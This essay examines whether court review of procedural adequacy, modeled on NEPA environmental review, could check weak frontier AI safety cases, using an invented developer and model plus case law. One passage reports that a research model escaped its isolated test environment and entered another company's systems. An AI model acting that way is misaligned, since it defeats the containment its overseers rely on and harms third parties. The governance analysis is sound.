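# Judicial review of procedural adequacy as a check on weak AI safety cases

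## Safety cases, environmental reviews and what it means to review procedure

A safety case is a document in which a developer argues, step by step and with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long written them. In the last few years, some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have started to write them too or have said that they will. A safety case can be weak without anyone outside the company noticing, and one idea for catching weak ones comes from American environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act. Since 1971, courts have conducted procedural adequacy review, checking whether agencies did the study properly without ruling on whether the project was a good idea.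 It is unclear whether something similar would make AI safety cases better, or only longer and more defensive.

### What a safety case contains

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. An invented example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a company called Norwell wants to sell access to a new model, Tern. Its safety case, cut down to one kind of harm, might run like this:

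- Objective: selling access to Tern must add less than one in a million per year to the chance of a biological attack that kills a thousand people or more.
- Argument: Tern cannot give someone without laboratory training enough help to make a dangerous pathogen, and people who do have the training gain little from it.
- Evidence: Norwell gave 60 novices a day to plan a laboratory procedure, half of them with Tern and half with a search engine, and both groups did equally badly. Five biologists then spent a week trying to coax useful instructions out of the model and got none.
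- Scope: the case holds for twelve months, for customers who reach Tern through Norwell's own servers with the content filters on. It lapses if Norwell trains the model further.

This is an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it is not capable enough to do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues use the same type of argument in their sketch, with a stricter limit (one in ten million per year for an event with a thousand deaths), but they don't claim that the sketch would be good enough for a real system. Inability arguments stop working once models become capable enough. A developer then has to argue that its safeguards hold, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe, and Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to assure that reliably.

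The developer bears the burden of proof, because the reader should assume that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. The claim also has to be about an outcome. "We tested Tern with the best available methods" describes a process, and it could be true even if Tern is not safe enough. Procedural review is therefore a slightly odd fit for safety cases, because a court would be examining the process behind a document whose purpose is to defend a claim about results.

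A risk assessment is narrower than a safety case. It estimates what harm a system could cause and how likely that harm is. Norwell's might list a dozen hazards and put the added chance of a biological attack at one in five million per year, with a wide margin of error. It could stop there, or it could report that the risk is high. The safety case uses that estimate as part of its evidence to argue that the risk is acceptable for this release, under these conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) holds that the risk assessment has to come first and that the safety case's argument has to rest on it. Otherwise a safety case becomes what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion.

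Frontier developers also publish safety frameworks, which are easy to confuse with both. A framework is a company-wide policy that names the dangerous capabilities the company will test for and the precautions each one triggers. A safety case covers a single system. If it cites the framework, it also has to explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

### Where safety cases come from, and who writes them for AI

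The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Industries such as energy and transport had traditionally assured safety by following fixed design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could obey every rule without thinking through how its own plant might fail. Safety cases made the operator responsible for working that out. The defense, aerospace, healthcare and self-driving car industries later adopted them.

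The safety case method that AI companies are borrowing has a less solid track record than its spread suggests. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way and some engineers think safety cases create false confidence.

Usually, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator uses it to decide whether to give approval. Among frontier developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, while OpenAI is still working toward them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026), OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It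 called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

That November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a system of safety reviews that splits a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reported that a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may halt training or withhold the release. The company had tightened its requirements after a research model broke out of its isolated test environment in July and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An internal advisory group can check the decisions at each stage, and a committee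 of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outside testers examine the most capable models before public release, but OpenAI decides whether to go ahead.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks under Californian and European rules. Because it describes a process, it falls somewhere between a safety framework and a safety case.

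### How NEPA works

At a Senate hearing in April 1969, witnesses led by the political scientist Lynton Caldwell urged Congress to include an "action-forcing" mechanism in what became the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The result was the environmental impact statement (EIS), and NEPA became the first federal statute to use that approach, according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States. NEPA requires an EIS to cover the project's environmental impact, its unavoidable harms, the alternatives, the trade-off between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any resources it would irreversibly commit.

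More than 100,000 federal actions a year fall under NEPA, and agencies sort them into three levels of review. Most don't require an environmental impact statement. The limits and shares below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025); the shares are historical estimates.

| Level of review | When an agency uses it | General limits | Share of actions |
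|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The agency has already found that actions of this type normally have no significant effect | Typically no further study | 95% or more |
| Environmental assessment | The agency expects no significant effect, or does not know | 75 pages, one year | About 4% |
| Environmental impact statement | A significant effect is reasonably foreseeable | 150–300 pages, two years | 1% or less |

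An environmental assessment ends in one of two ways. Either the agency issues a "finding of no significant impact" and moves on, or it concludes that significant effects are likely and starts an EIS. The traditional path of an EIS looks like this:

1. The agency announces the project and asks other agencies and the public which effects and alternatives it should study, a step known as scoping.
2. It publishes a draft.
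3. Other agencies, companies, residents and campaign groups send in comments.
4. It publishes a final statement that responds to the comments. If the project or the facts change in an important way, it adds a supplement.
5. It decides, and explains the decision in a public record.

Opponents usually can't sue until the agency takes final action, because courts don't review drafts. They still have reason to comment early, since a judge may refuse to hear an objection they never raised with the agency. Plaintiffs have historically challenged fewer than 1% of actions under NEPA. But most of those actions were categorical exclusions, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a full EIS ends up in court.

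The steps are less uniform than they used to be. They came from government-wide regulations by the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, which withdrew them in 2025 and made the withdrawal final in January 2026 (*Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury notes that each agency's own procedures are now the main framework. Congress may change the process further. On November 19, 2026, the Senate passed a broad permitting bill that affects NEPA reviews, among others (Geman, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, 2026). Critics warned that its shorter timelines and narrower access to courts could weaken scrutiny (Jones, *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*, 2026). The bill still needed approval from the House and the president when the Senate voted.

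### Three ways to check the same document

NEPA does not require an agency to choose the greener option. In the Supreme Court's words, it "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." An agency may publish an EIS predicting that a road will ruin a wetland, and then build the road. A court reviews the administrative record, meaning the documents the agency had before it when it decided, and asks whether the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences and whether its analysis was reasonable and reasonably explained.

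People confuse procedural review with two other kinds of check, one much stronger and one much weaker. Norwell's safety case shows the differences if we add two facts. First, Norwell ran its trial with novices on a version of Tern from before the last six weeks of training. Second, one of its biologists warned in a memo that a day was too short for novices to learn to use the model well. The safety case mentions neither fact. Suppose a law lets a court review the safety case.

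A bare check that the document exists would take an afternoon. It would establish whether Norwell filed a safety case before the release date and whether that safety case has an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. Norwell meets both requirements, so it passes.

In a review of the outcome, the judge would decide whether selling access to Tern adds less than one in a million to the yearly risk, and whether one in a million is low enough. This would require hearing rival experts and settling on a view about biological weapons. Norwell could lose with an excellent safety case if the judge found the model too dangerous, or win with a sloppy one if the model turned out to be harmless.

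In a procedural adequacy review, the judge compares the safety case with the documents Norwell had at the time, without estimating the risk. The judge asks why results from the older version should hold for the one on sale, and what Norwell did about the memo. Norwell has no written answer to either question, so the safety case fails. The court can send the decision back for more work (remand) and can cancel the release in the meantime (vacatur). Norwell can then fix the first problem by rerunning the trial on the final model or by writing a reasoned explanation of why six weeks of extra training could not have mattered. Either might satisfy the court, after which Norwell may sell access to Tern even if the judge thinks the plan is reckless.

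Rerunning the trial would teach Norwell something about its model. Writing the explanation might also do so if someone had to think hard to produce it, but it might only add four pages and teach Norwell nothing. Much of the disagreement over court review is about whether reruns or written explanations are the more common response.

The three checks are also harder to separate in practice than in the example. A judge has to understand some of the science to decide whether an explanation is reasonable. A demanding judge can come close to ruling on the outcome, while a very deferential one may do little more than confirm that the document exists.

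### Agencies and companies

NEPA applies to government agencies and covers private projects only when an agency funds them or has to approve them. If a mining company needs a federal permit, the agency must ensure that the environmental review is adequate, and opponents who think it is inadequate sue the agency. Private companies write AI safety cases and generally don't need a federal permit to release a model, so there is usually no agency decision for a court to examine. To allow court review, a legislature would have to either let judges examine the company's safety case directly or require an agency to approve it and let judges examine the approval.

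A public agency is responsible for an environmental impact statement, while a company writes its own safety case. This difference affects nearly every lesson one might draw from environmental law. Judges defer to agencies, accepting reasonable judgments they might not have made themselves, partly because an agency is an expert public body. A company such as Norwell has experts too, but it stands to make money from a favorable answer. An agency must also publish its impact statement along with the comments on it, whereas a company might show its safety case to no one beyond its board.

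An environmental impact statement can be adequate even if it discloses severe harm, but a safety case fails unless it concludes that the system is safe enough. The closest equivalent to a safety case under NEPA is probably an environmental assessment that ends in a finding of no significant impact, because there too the agency has to defend a reassuring conclusion.

There are four positions on what to do about weak safety cases. Supporters of court review believe that assessors will reason more carefully if they expect a judge to read their reasoning. Skeptics expect companies to write analysis that is designed to survive a lawsuit and adds nothing to the decision. Others would have experts review safety cases instead, since they can tell a bad experiment from a good one without a trial. Still others would prefer binding limits on the risk itself, because a company can explain a dangerous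 decision well and still go through with it.

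## How American courts test an environmental impact statement

NEPA gives opponents of a project no general right to sue, so most of them sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge the final decisions of federal agencies. Kavanaugh (2025) acknowledged in a footnote to the Supreme Court's ruling in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that some have doubted whether Congress expected judges to enforce NEPA at all. In 1971 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, decided in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* that judges could enforce it, and the Supreme Court has treated compliance with NEPA as reviewable ever since.

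### What judges may ask

The Supreme Court spent the next three decades narrowing the review. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), it barred judges from substituting their own view of a project's environmental consequences for the agency's. In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), it described the aim of NEPA as a "fully informed and well-considered decision," which need not be the decision the judges would have made. It also let agencies use common sense in choosing which alternatives to study. The Court stated the limit most bluntly in *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* (1980), saying that once an agency has considered the environmental consequences, a judge may not choose a different course of action for it.

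Two Supreme Court rulings from 1989 gave agencies more discretion. *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* treated disputes over whether an agency had studied enough as mainly factual, and held that judges should defer to the agency on them. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* confirmed that an agency may decide that other values outweigh the environmental harm.

*Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004) limited what an agency has to study. The president had decided to let Mexican trucks into the United States once a federal agency wrote the application rules. More trucks would mean more pollution, but the agency had no power to keep them out, so the Court held that the agency didn't have to analyze the pollution.

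*Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, counts 18 NEPA cases in the Supreme Court. The agencies won all of them, so only lower-court rulings show what makes an assessment fail.

### What makes an assessment fail

Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute means, so they can interpret the word "detailed" in NEPA without deferring to the agency. But whether a particular EIS contains enough detail is mostly a factual question, on which the agency's view usually prevails. Judges should defer most to an agency's scientific predictions.

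The test for the rest comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), which was not a NEPA case. Under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, an agency's reasoning fails if it does any of the following:

- relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider
- entirely overlooks an important aspect of the problem
- explains its decision in a way that contradicts the evidence
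- reaches a conclusion too implausible to pass as a difference of expert opinion.

A judge can often spot the second and third of these by comparing the agency's explanation with its files. In practice, a "hard look" is mostly this comparison. Courts use the phrase for the serious consideration an agency must give to a project's consequences, and how much is enough depends heavily on the facts and the judge.

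Six defects come up repeatedly. Several of the examples are from Danko and colleagues, and two are from *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a review by WilmerHale, a law firm that advises developers. Most of the examples involve environmental assessments or exemptions from review rather than a full EIS.

- The agency leaves out an effect. In *Sierra Club v. U.S. Department of Transportation* (2025), the D.C. Circuit faulted the department for deciding that a rule on liquefied natural gas needed no EIS without taking a hard look at public safety.
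- It considers no serious alternatives. A federal court in Alaska found that the Forest Service had built its own growth projections into the stated purpose of a project. That ruled out reasonable alternatives before the agency had looked at them.
- It ignores contrary evidence. In *WildEarth Guardians v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled against the department's Wildlife Services program for failing to deal with scientific uncertainty. An agency has to engage with contrary research even if it disagrees with it.
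- It relies on unsupported assumptions. The Forest Service had exempted commercial thinning of forests from detailed review, with no limit on acreage. In *Oregon Wild v. U.S. Forest Service* (2026), a court struck down the exemption because the agency had not supported its claim that thinning on any scale would have insignificant effects.
- It shuts out or fails to answer comments. The Congressional Research Service notes that a court may rule against an agency that never explains why options proposed by the public would not work. A court in Washington state canceled a Forest Service review partly because its maps and plans were too vague for anyone to comment on meaningfully.
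- It fails to update its analysis. In *North Cascades Conservation Council v. U.S. Forest Service* (2025), the agency had added a second forest restoration project after a fire. Its final assessment did not discuss the combined effects of the two projects, and the Ninth Circuit held that it should have.

Norwell's safety case has at least two of these defects. The company ignored the biologist's memo, and it relied on a trial of an older version of Tern. A written explanation might easily repair the second defect. The Congressional Research Service reports that when an agency reuses an old analysis and nothing important has changed, even a one-paragraph explanation may be enough, as long as the agency documented that it had considered the question.

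### The record and the remedies

A judge decides a NEPA case without a jury, from the administrative record, and typically accepts the facts as the agency found them. The parties normally can't retry the science with new experts, which gives critics another reason to submit their evidence early. Courts don't always insist that the agency explain what it left out. WilmerHale found cases in which judges inferred the limits an agency had set on what to study and then deferred to that apparent choice.

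When an agency loses, the judge can send the decision back to the agency (remand), cancel it (vacatur), or do both. The judge can also issue an injunction, which orders the agency to do something or to stop. Injunctions are less common because the plaintiff must show, among other things, an irreparable injury that a milder remedy would not fix. Vacatur has long been the ordinary remedy, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it is not automatic. The D.C. Circuit and some other courts weigh the seriousness of the agency's mistakes against the disruption that vacatur would cause.

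Courts that find errors in an agency's review often leave its action in place because vacatur, or setting the action aside, would be too disruptive. Danko and colleagues found three appeals in 2025 in which the outcome depended on the choice of remedy, and the courts left the agency's action in place in all three. In *City of Port Isabel v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, the D.C. Circuit found errors but did not want to disrupt the projects because of them. In a case about tourist flights over national parks, one judge pointed out that immediate vacatur would leave the groups that had won worse off than if they had never sued.

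A project also becomes harder to cancel as it progresses. WilmerHale tells developers that starting construction can strengthen their case against vacatur. A company could make a similar argument about an AI model that thousands of businesses already use.

### The Utah railway

The Uinta Basin, in Utah and Colorado, holds large reserves of waxy crude, an oil so thick that producers haul it out in heated tanker trucks. In 2020, a coalition of seven Utah counties asked the Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, for permission to build an 88-mile line connecting the basin to the national rail network. Trains could then carry the oil to refineries on the Gulf Coast.

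The Board published a draft EIS, held six public meetings and received more than 1,900 comments. The final version, from August 2021, was more than 3,600 pages long. The main report took up about 600 of those pages, and the rest were appendices and responses to comments. The Board approved the railway that December.

The agency had studied how the railway itself would affect wetlands, wildlife and air quality. It spent less effort on the drilling the railway would encourage in Utah and the refining that would follow in Louisiana and Texas. It forecast the number of extra wells and estimated that the added oil could produce emissions equal to 0.04% to 0.1% of the global total. (Ireland and Sweden each produce about 0.1%.) It declined to go further because it had no authority over wells or refineries, considered future drilling speculative, and did not know which refineries would buy the oil.

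Several environmental groups sued, as did Eagle County in Colorado, which most of the oil trains would cross. In 2023, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the effects of drilling and refining were reasonably foreseeable and that the Board should have analyzed them more fully. The Board could, for example, have estimated refinery pollution in the regions likely to receive the oil. The court also found unexplained errors in the Board's analysis of the extra trains running beside the Colorado River, along with violations of other statutes. It vacated the EIS and the approval.

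The Supreme Court considered only the question about drilling and refining. On May 29, 2025, it reversed the D.C. Circuit 8–0, as SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* records. Justice Neil Gorsuch took no part. Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, gave two reasons for the reversal.

One reason was that the D.C. Circuit had not deferred enough. An agency writing an EIS must make many choices about how far to look and how much detail to include, and judges should not "micromanage" those choices if they fall "within a broad zone of reasonableness." Kavanaugh blamed intrusive courts for delays and ever longer statements. He used the phrase "hard look" only to describe what the D.C. Circuit had demanded.

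The other reason was that NEPA requires an agency to study the "proposed action," which here meant 88 miles of track. The agency must consider effects of the track that appear later or elsewhere, such as runoff that harms fish many miles downstream, but not the effects of separate projects, even if those projects are foreseeable and would never happen without the railway. The Board's case was stronger still because it had no authority over drilling and refining.

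Kavanaugh also made it harder to get a project canceled. Even if an EIS falls short, a court need not vacate the approval unless there is reason to believe that the agency might have rejected the project after a fuller analysis. So even if the Board had drawn the line in the wrong place, the railway could still have gone ahead, because the Board might well have approved it anyway.

This part of the ruling would not fit safety cases well. Because NEPA allows harmful projects, a gap in an EIS may make no difference to the outcome. A safety case with a serious gap in its evidence does not justify approval, whatever the company would have decided with better evidence. But a legislature that copied the NEPA standard unchanged would also adopt its lenient remedy. Norwell's critics would then have to argue that the company might have kept Tern off the market if it had read its own biologist's memo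 more carefully.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the majority had relied too heavily on policy. She would have asked first whether the agency has legal power to act on a given harm. If not, the agency can leave that harm out. If the agency has the power but omits the harm as too remote, a court should ask whether that choice was arbitrary. The first question decided the railway case, because railroads must carry any cargo on reasonable request and the Board could not reject a line over what its customers would do with the oil.

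The two approaches differ when an agency has the power to prevent a harm. Under Sotomayor's approach, the more power the agency has, the greater its duty to study the harm. The majority gives the agency wide freedom to treat the harm as part of a separate project. A safety regulator with the power to block a model because of what customers might build with it would therefore face a heavier burden under Sotomayor's approach.

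### How agencies have fared since

Lawyers disagreed about how much the ruling changed. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) left open whether the Court had clarified the old standard, modified it or announced a new one. After the ruling, agencies won more often. The table uses the appeals that Danko and colleagues counted for 2025, split at the date of the ruling, and the appeals up to May 2026 listed in Danko's *Recent U.S. Case Law in a Year of Change* (2026).

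| Appeals court decisions | Agency won | Split result | Agency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, before *Seven County* | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| 2025, after *Seven County* | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| January to May 2026 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are small, and the mix of cases may also have changed. Agencies also had a strong record before the ruling. *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* (Waters, 2026) reports that a document submitted to Congress put their success rate on appeal at about 80% from 2013 through 2022. Still, the change from 11 outright wins in 19 cases to 15 in 16 is large.

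Trial courts have been less forgiving. WilmerHale looked at 44 trial and appeals court decisions that applied *Seven County* in its first year and found that agencies won more than 80%. Agencies won nearly all of the appeals, so most of their losses probably came from trial courts. The Alaska, Oregon and Washington rulings described earlier all came after *Seven County*.

Courts have rarely stopped a project even when the agency lost. By March 2026, they had vacated only three agency actions since the ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026). When challengers did win, the agency had usually left an obvious gap in its analysis. In two cases, the Forest Service had concluded that logging projects would not significantly affect grizzly bear habitat, but it had not worked out where dozens of miles of new roads would go.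 In April, a court in Washington, D.C., ruled against agencies that had exempted a project affecting the city's bike lanes from detailed review without analyzing its effect on public safety or explaining their reasoning.

Disputes about method are now much harder to win. *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline case in which the D.C. Circuit upheld the agency's analysis while conceding that the agency could perhaps have taken a different approach. In another case, the Ninth Circuit, traditionally more open to environmental groups, remarked that an agency did not have to "compose the Aeneid." Melissa Hornbein, a lawyer who brings such cases, told Bloomberg Government that judges defer partly because they are unwilling or unable to dig into technical arguments.

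Environmental assessments are probably the nearest thing to a safety case under NEPA, so the figures for them may be the most relevant. Danko and colleagues found that in 2025 agencies won outright in 60% of 15 appeals about environmental assessments and 83% of 12 appeals about full statements. The gap may exist because a short study with a reassuring conclusion is easier to attack than a long study that reports harm. With so few cases, it could also be chance. It may not last either, because the Eighth Circuit has since held that deference applies with even greater force to environmental assessments, since the law requires less of them.

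The Supreme Court is also considering how early a critic can sue. In 2021, the Air Force applied to renew a permit for destroying old munitions on a beach in Guam, and a local nonprofit sued before the territory's regulator had ruled on the application. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed and held that NEPA applied. Law360's *Justices Wary Of Prolonging Guam Ammo Disposal Suit* reports that at the argument in October 2026, the justices seemed reluctant to rule that the group had sued too soon.

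### Fewer rules to enforce

While courts became more deferential, the government also cut back the procedures they enforce. After the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its government-wide regulations, seven major departments and agencies rewrote their own procedures in the summer of 2025. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program reports that several replaced some or all of their binding rules with non-binding guidance. The new procedures generally make publishing a draft EIS optional, reduce opportunities for public comment, narrow the effects that agencies must study and exempt more projects. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves gas pipelines, dropped its requirement to study cumulative effects, the combined impact of a project and others around it. The Council's chair said that NEPA's "regulatory reign of terror has ended," according to the White House's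 *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026).

The cuts continued in 2026. The Council's earlier guidance required an agency to check whether the predictions in past reviews had come true before using those reviews to exempt a category of projects. New guidance in April dropped that requirement. In June, the Council withdrew 18 older guidance documents, some dating back to the 1970s.

The SPEED Act, which the House passed in December 2025, would write the Court's deference into law and give judges 180 days to rule. A Senate bill would send more challenges straight to the appeals courts, according to Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push*. On December 2, 2026, Waters cited reporting that Congress had passed a permitting bill with tighter review deadlines, but could not confirm whether it had become law.

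Most of the rulings since *Seven County* concern reviews agencies carried out under the old rules. WilmerHale expects agencies to do even better once courts review decisions made under the new rules, particularly on cumulative effects, where agencies still lose some cases. The new rules may also shorten the record that judges review, because an agency that publishes no draft and invites few comments will receive fewer objections that a court could fault it for ignoring.

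## The argument that the threat of a lawsuit makes assessors think harder

Agencies now win most NEPA cases, and courts often leave a project in place even when the agency loses. Supporters of court review can accept both facts, because their argument is mainly about what happens months or years earlier, when someone is writing the assessment and knows that an opponent's lawyer may go through it line by line. The argument has four premises:

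1. The people who assess a project usually have an interest in a favorable answer.
2. They write a different assessment if a hostile reader can use its gaps to stop the project.
3. Most of the difference comes before any lawsuit, because they expect one.
4. A judge can tell that analysis is missing without deciding who is right about the science.

### From the assessor's interest to the judge's question

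An honest assessor can still have an interest in a favorable answer. The Forest Service used to judge its field staff partly on whether they met timber quotas, and it drew a significant share of its budget from timber sales, according to *Too Many Things To Do* (Biber 2009), an article about agencies with conflicting goals. A forester in that position could sincerely believe that a logging plan was fine for wildlife, and few colleagues had a reason to check. *Through Another's Eyes* (Doremus 2011) calls this "mission agency syndrome," the tendency to play down whatever conflicts with an agency's main job. It also describes two habits that can mislead assessors with no stake in the answer: recycling old analysis, and assuming that what has never gone wrong never will. Norwell's assessors could be misled in all these ways, because the company makes money if it releases Tern, it can copy most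 of the safety case from the last model's, and none of its own earlier models has caused a disaster.

Reviewers without power over an agency may have little effect on its assessments. In NEPA's early years, the Council on Environmental Quality had few resources and could not sanction agencies that ignored the law, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *New NEPA Study Published by Environmental Law Institute Staff Member* (1976). The Environmental Protection Agency has to comment on other agencies' impact statements, but Biber cites evidence that it was reluctant to criticize them harshly. An opponent who sues has no working relationship with the agency to protect and will look for the weakest part of the document. If a judge agrees that this part is inadequate, the project may stop.

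Hudson (2023) notes that lawsuits over NEPA reviews are uncommon. The threat of a suit can still affect reviews that nobody challenges, because an agency can't be sure which projects will end up in court and so has some reason to prepare for a suit on anything contentious. People who want shorter reviews accept this too. *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time?* (2026), an article published by the law firm Holland & Hart, attributes long reviews partly to agencies' fear of litigation. The dispute is over whether that fear improves the analysis.

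The prospect of a lawsuit can also lead an agency to redesign a project so that its effects are too small to require a full EIS. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) credits this point to the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen, and warns that an agency may also abandon useful work, such as managing forests to reduce the risk of fire. Part of the incentive is the cost of an EIS. The threat of a suit adds to it by making it risky for the agency to claim that the effects are insignificant without reducing them. If a law required a full safety case only for models with advanced biological skills, Norwell might remove virology papers from Tern's training data to avoid writing one. Removing them could reduce the risk more than the safety case would have.

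The claim about judges holds up well when an assessment leaves something out. In the grizzly bear cases, judges didn't need to know how bears respond to roads, because the Forest Service had never worked out where the roads would go. A judge could see just as easily that Norwell had tested an older version of Tern. But if Norwell had run a badly designed trial on the right version, a judge would probably need an expert to notice, and might well defer to the company anyway.

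### How specialists gain influence

Fear of a lawsuit gives an agency a motive to do better analysis, but the agency also needs people who know how to do it. Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, explains how the pressure led them to acquire that expertise. Legal Planet illustrates the mechanism with a dam-building agency run by civil engineers who care mostly about building. NEPA requires the agency to study the effects on fish, so it hires fisheries scientists. They can do the analysis, and they also tend to care about fish. As employees, they can object to a design early in its development.

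The threat of a lawsuit gives such an objection more force. It is harder for an engineer to overrule a scientist who says that a dam will block spawning salmon if the scientist can add that a judge may halt construction because the agency ignored the salmon. Biber stresses that hiring the staff changes the agency's priorities, whether or not anyone learns from the documents they write.

According to Biber, Taylor found that NEPA sped up an existing rise in the number of environmental specialists at both agencies. Taylor thought the EIS process had been most successful at establishing a group inside each agency that spoke for the environment. It also gave outsiders analysis they could use to put political pressure on the agency. Taylor saw better environmental decision-making at both agencies, but found that improvements tended to come where they interfered least with a project's other goals.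 Taylor also questioned whether NEPA's procedures had changed the quality of the Corps's decisions.

Specialists seem to need continued support from outside. Biber cites Richard Andrews, who compared the Corps with the Soil Conservation Service in 1976. The Corps rarely made significant changes to existing projects without pressure from outside the federal government. The Soil Conservation Service, which was straightening and deepening streams, also faced pressure from environmental groups, but farm organizations and members of Congress shielded it. It implemented NEPA less effectively, and Andrews thought weaker pressure was part of the reason. Biber concludes that the ability to enforce NEPA's procedures in court was one of the most important factors in whatever success the law had in changing agencies. Taylor's account would predict this contrast between the two agencies, but the comparison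 is weak evidence because it covers only two agencies and they differed in many other ways.

An agency can also hire specialists and then ignore them. Some of the Corps's environmental units had little or no influence on its priorities, and some agencies paid consultants to write their statements, so the new expertise stayed outside the agency. Shapiro (2017), in *Structure and Process*, interviewed 16 practitioners of environmental assessment and 16 of cost-benefit analysis, and found that where an agency places its analysts affects the analysis. The jobs can also disappear. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need a U.S. Permitting Corps* reports that the number of federal staff working on permits has fallen by 20–30% since the beginning of 2025.

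The threat of a lawsuit also puts more pressure on individual projects than on the policies behind them. *The National Environmental Policy Act and Agency Policy Making* (1976) complained that opponents had challenged many highways in court while nobody had meaningfully evaluated the highway program. Judicial review of AI safety cases could have the same weakness. Norwell might have to defend its release of Tern in detail but never its plan to train a much more capable model every year.

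### What enforcement adds to disclosure

A company that must publish an assessment but faces no consequences for an empty one can protect itself by being vague. If a court can reject the assessment for failing to address an obvious problem, being vague becomes risky too.

Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, describe two weak assessments of algorithms. One comes from Canada, which requires federal agencies to fill in a questionnaire before they use automated systems to make decisions. Mehta and colleagues looked at a completed questionnaire for a tool that assesses employee reviews and found little about why the tool might go wrong. Many of the questions called for a yes or no, with no room to elaborate. The researchers suspected the process might work mainly as a rubber stamp.

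Written descriptions can still lack detail. China requires companies to describe their algorithms in short written answers, but two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment found one partly public filing, about the "hot search" list on the Chinese social network Weibo, so general that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed its contents. This suggests that a legal duty to file is not enough unless someone also reads the answers and can reject them.

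### Proposals for algorithms

Several American scholars have applied the NEPA model to computing, though they emphasize the assessment more than the lawsuit. In 2015, Michael Froomkin drew on environmental impact statements to propose a "Privacy Impact Notice" for mass surveillance. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, AI Now Institute, 2018) offered public agencies a framework similar to an environmental impact assessment, meant to help affected communities judge where, if anywhere, an agency's use of an algorithm was acceptable.

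Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, extends the idea to private companies. In Selbst's account, the assessment should make developers think about social harms while they can still change the design, and it should leave a record of their choices that regulators and the public can learn from. The first purpose requires the company to finish the assessment before it releases the system, and the second requires it to explain its reasoning in its own words, because a fixed questionnaire only covers problems that regulators already know about.

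Selbst says that AI Now's proposal and an earlier one of his own rely on publication and a duty to answer public comments. His 2021 article leaves open whether a court or a regulator should oversee the assessments. He has serious doubts about an adversarial approach, because regulators need the cooperation of companies, which hold the information and expertise that an assessment requires. He expects that a simple penalty for failing to file would lead companies to treat the assessment as a form to fill in. Requiring full publication could also lead companies worried about competitors and critics to write in vaguer terms.

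Selbst also draws on Lauren Edelman, a sociologist who studied how employers responded to anti-discrimination law. Edelman found that when the law was ambiguous, employers created offices, policies and training programs that looked like compliance and often achieved little. Judges then accepted those structures as evidence that the employer was obeying the law. This is a problem for the claim that judges can spot missing analysis, because a judge might see that Norwell has a safety team, a review board and a long safety case, and assume that somebody did the analysis. Selbst proposes writing some concrete minimum standards into the law, which would leave a company less room to decide for itself what compliance means. But Edelman also found that compliance staff who believed in the purpose of the law could make the same structures work, which is close to what Taylor found about environmental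 specialists.

### Norwell's safety team

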